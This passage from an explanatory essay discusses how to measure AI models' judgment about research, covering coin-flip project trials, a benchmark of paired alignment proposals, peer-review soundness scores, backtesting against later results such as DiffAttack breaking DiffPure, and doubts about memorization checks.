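A lab could test a judge on real projects. Whenever its researchers thought two projects were about equally promising, it could toss a coin to decide which to run and record which one the judge would have chosen. If the judge is good, projects where the coin and the judge agreed should succeed more often than those where they disagreed. If the success rates were 30% and 20%, detecting the difference would take almost 300 projects, so the test would be practical for projects that agents can finish in a day but not for ones that last six months.

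### Alignment research

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has fewer outcomes that researchers agree on. Some questions resolve clearly, such as whether an attack gets past a particular defense. Others, such as whether a training method will keep a much more capable model honest, can't resolve until such a model exists, so a result on today's models is only a surrogate for that outcome.

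Without outcomes, researchers have used expert opinion instead. Baig and colleagues' benchmark has 92 pairs of safety proposals, and they estimate human agreement at 77%. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error on that score is about 10 points. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would require nearly 400 pairs.

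The labels record which proposal experienced researchers preferred after discussing it, not which one worked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the benchmark doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model trained on such labels could learn the researchers' mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues warn.

Peer review provides more labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. But those reviewers had read the finished papers, so their scores may reflect both how good the plan was and how well it was carried out.

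A comment on the LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposes testing a model's research judgment against later results. Its example is DiffPure, a defense against images altered to fool a classifier. A model whose training ended just after DiffPure appeared would suggest how to break it, and an evaluator would compare the suggestion with DiffAttack, a later method that worked. No expert would have to predict whether the suggestion would succeed, and trainers could build similar questions from other defenses that researchers have since broken.

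Here again, though, the counterfactual is missing, so a model that proposed a different attack would get a poor score even if its attack would have worked better. For attacks on software, trainers can often run the proposal instead of relying on the original history. They can't do this if the proposal needs a year of work or a model that doesn't exist yet.

Such tests also depend on the model not having read about the later result. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tests models on completing safety papers and checks whether they had memorized them, but a comment on the post casts doubt on that check. One figure indicates that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had memorized a paper published that December. If the comment's dates are right, the check can flag papers the model could not have seen, and discarding them would shrink an already small supply of alignment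 outcomes.
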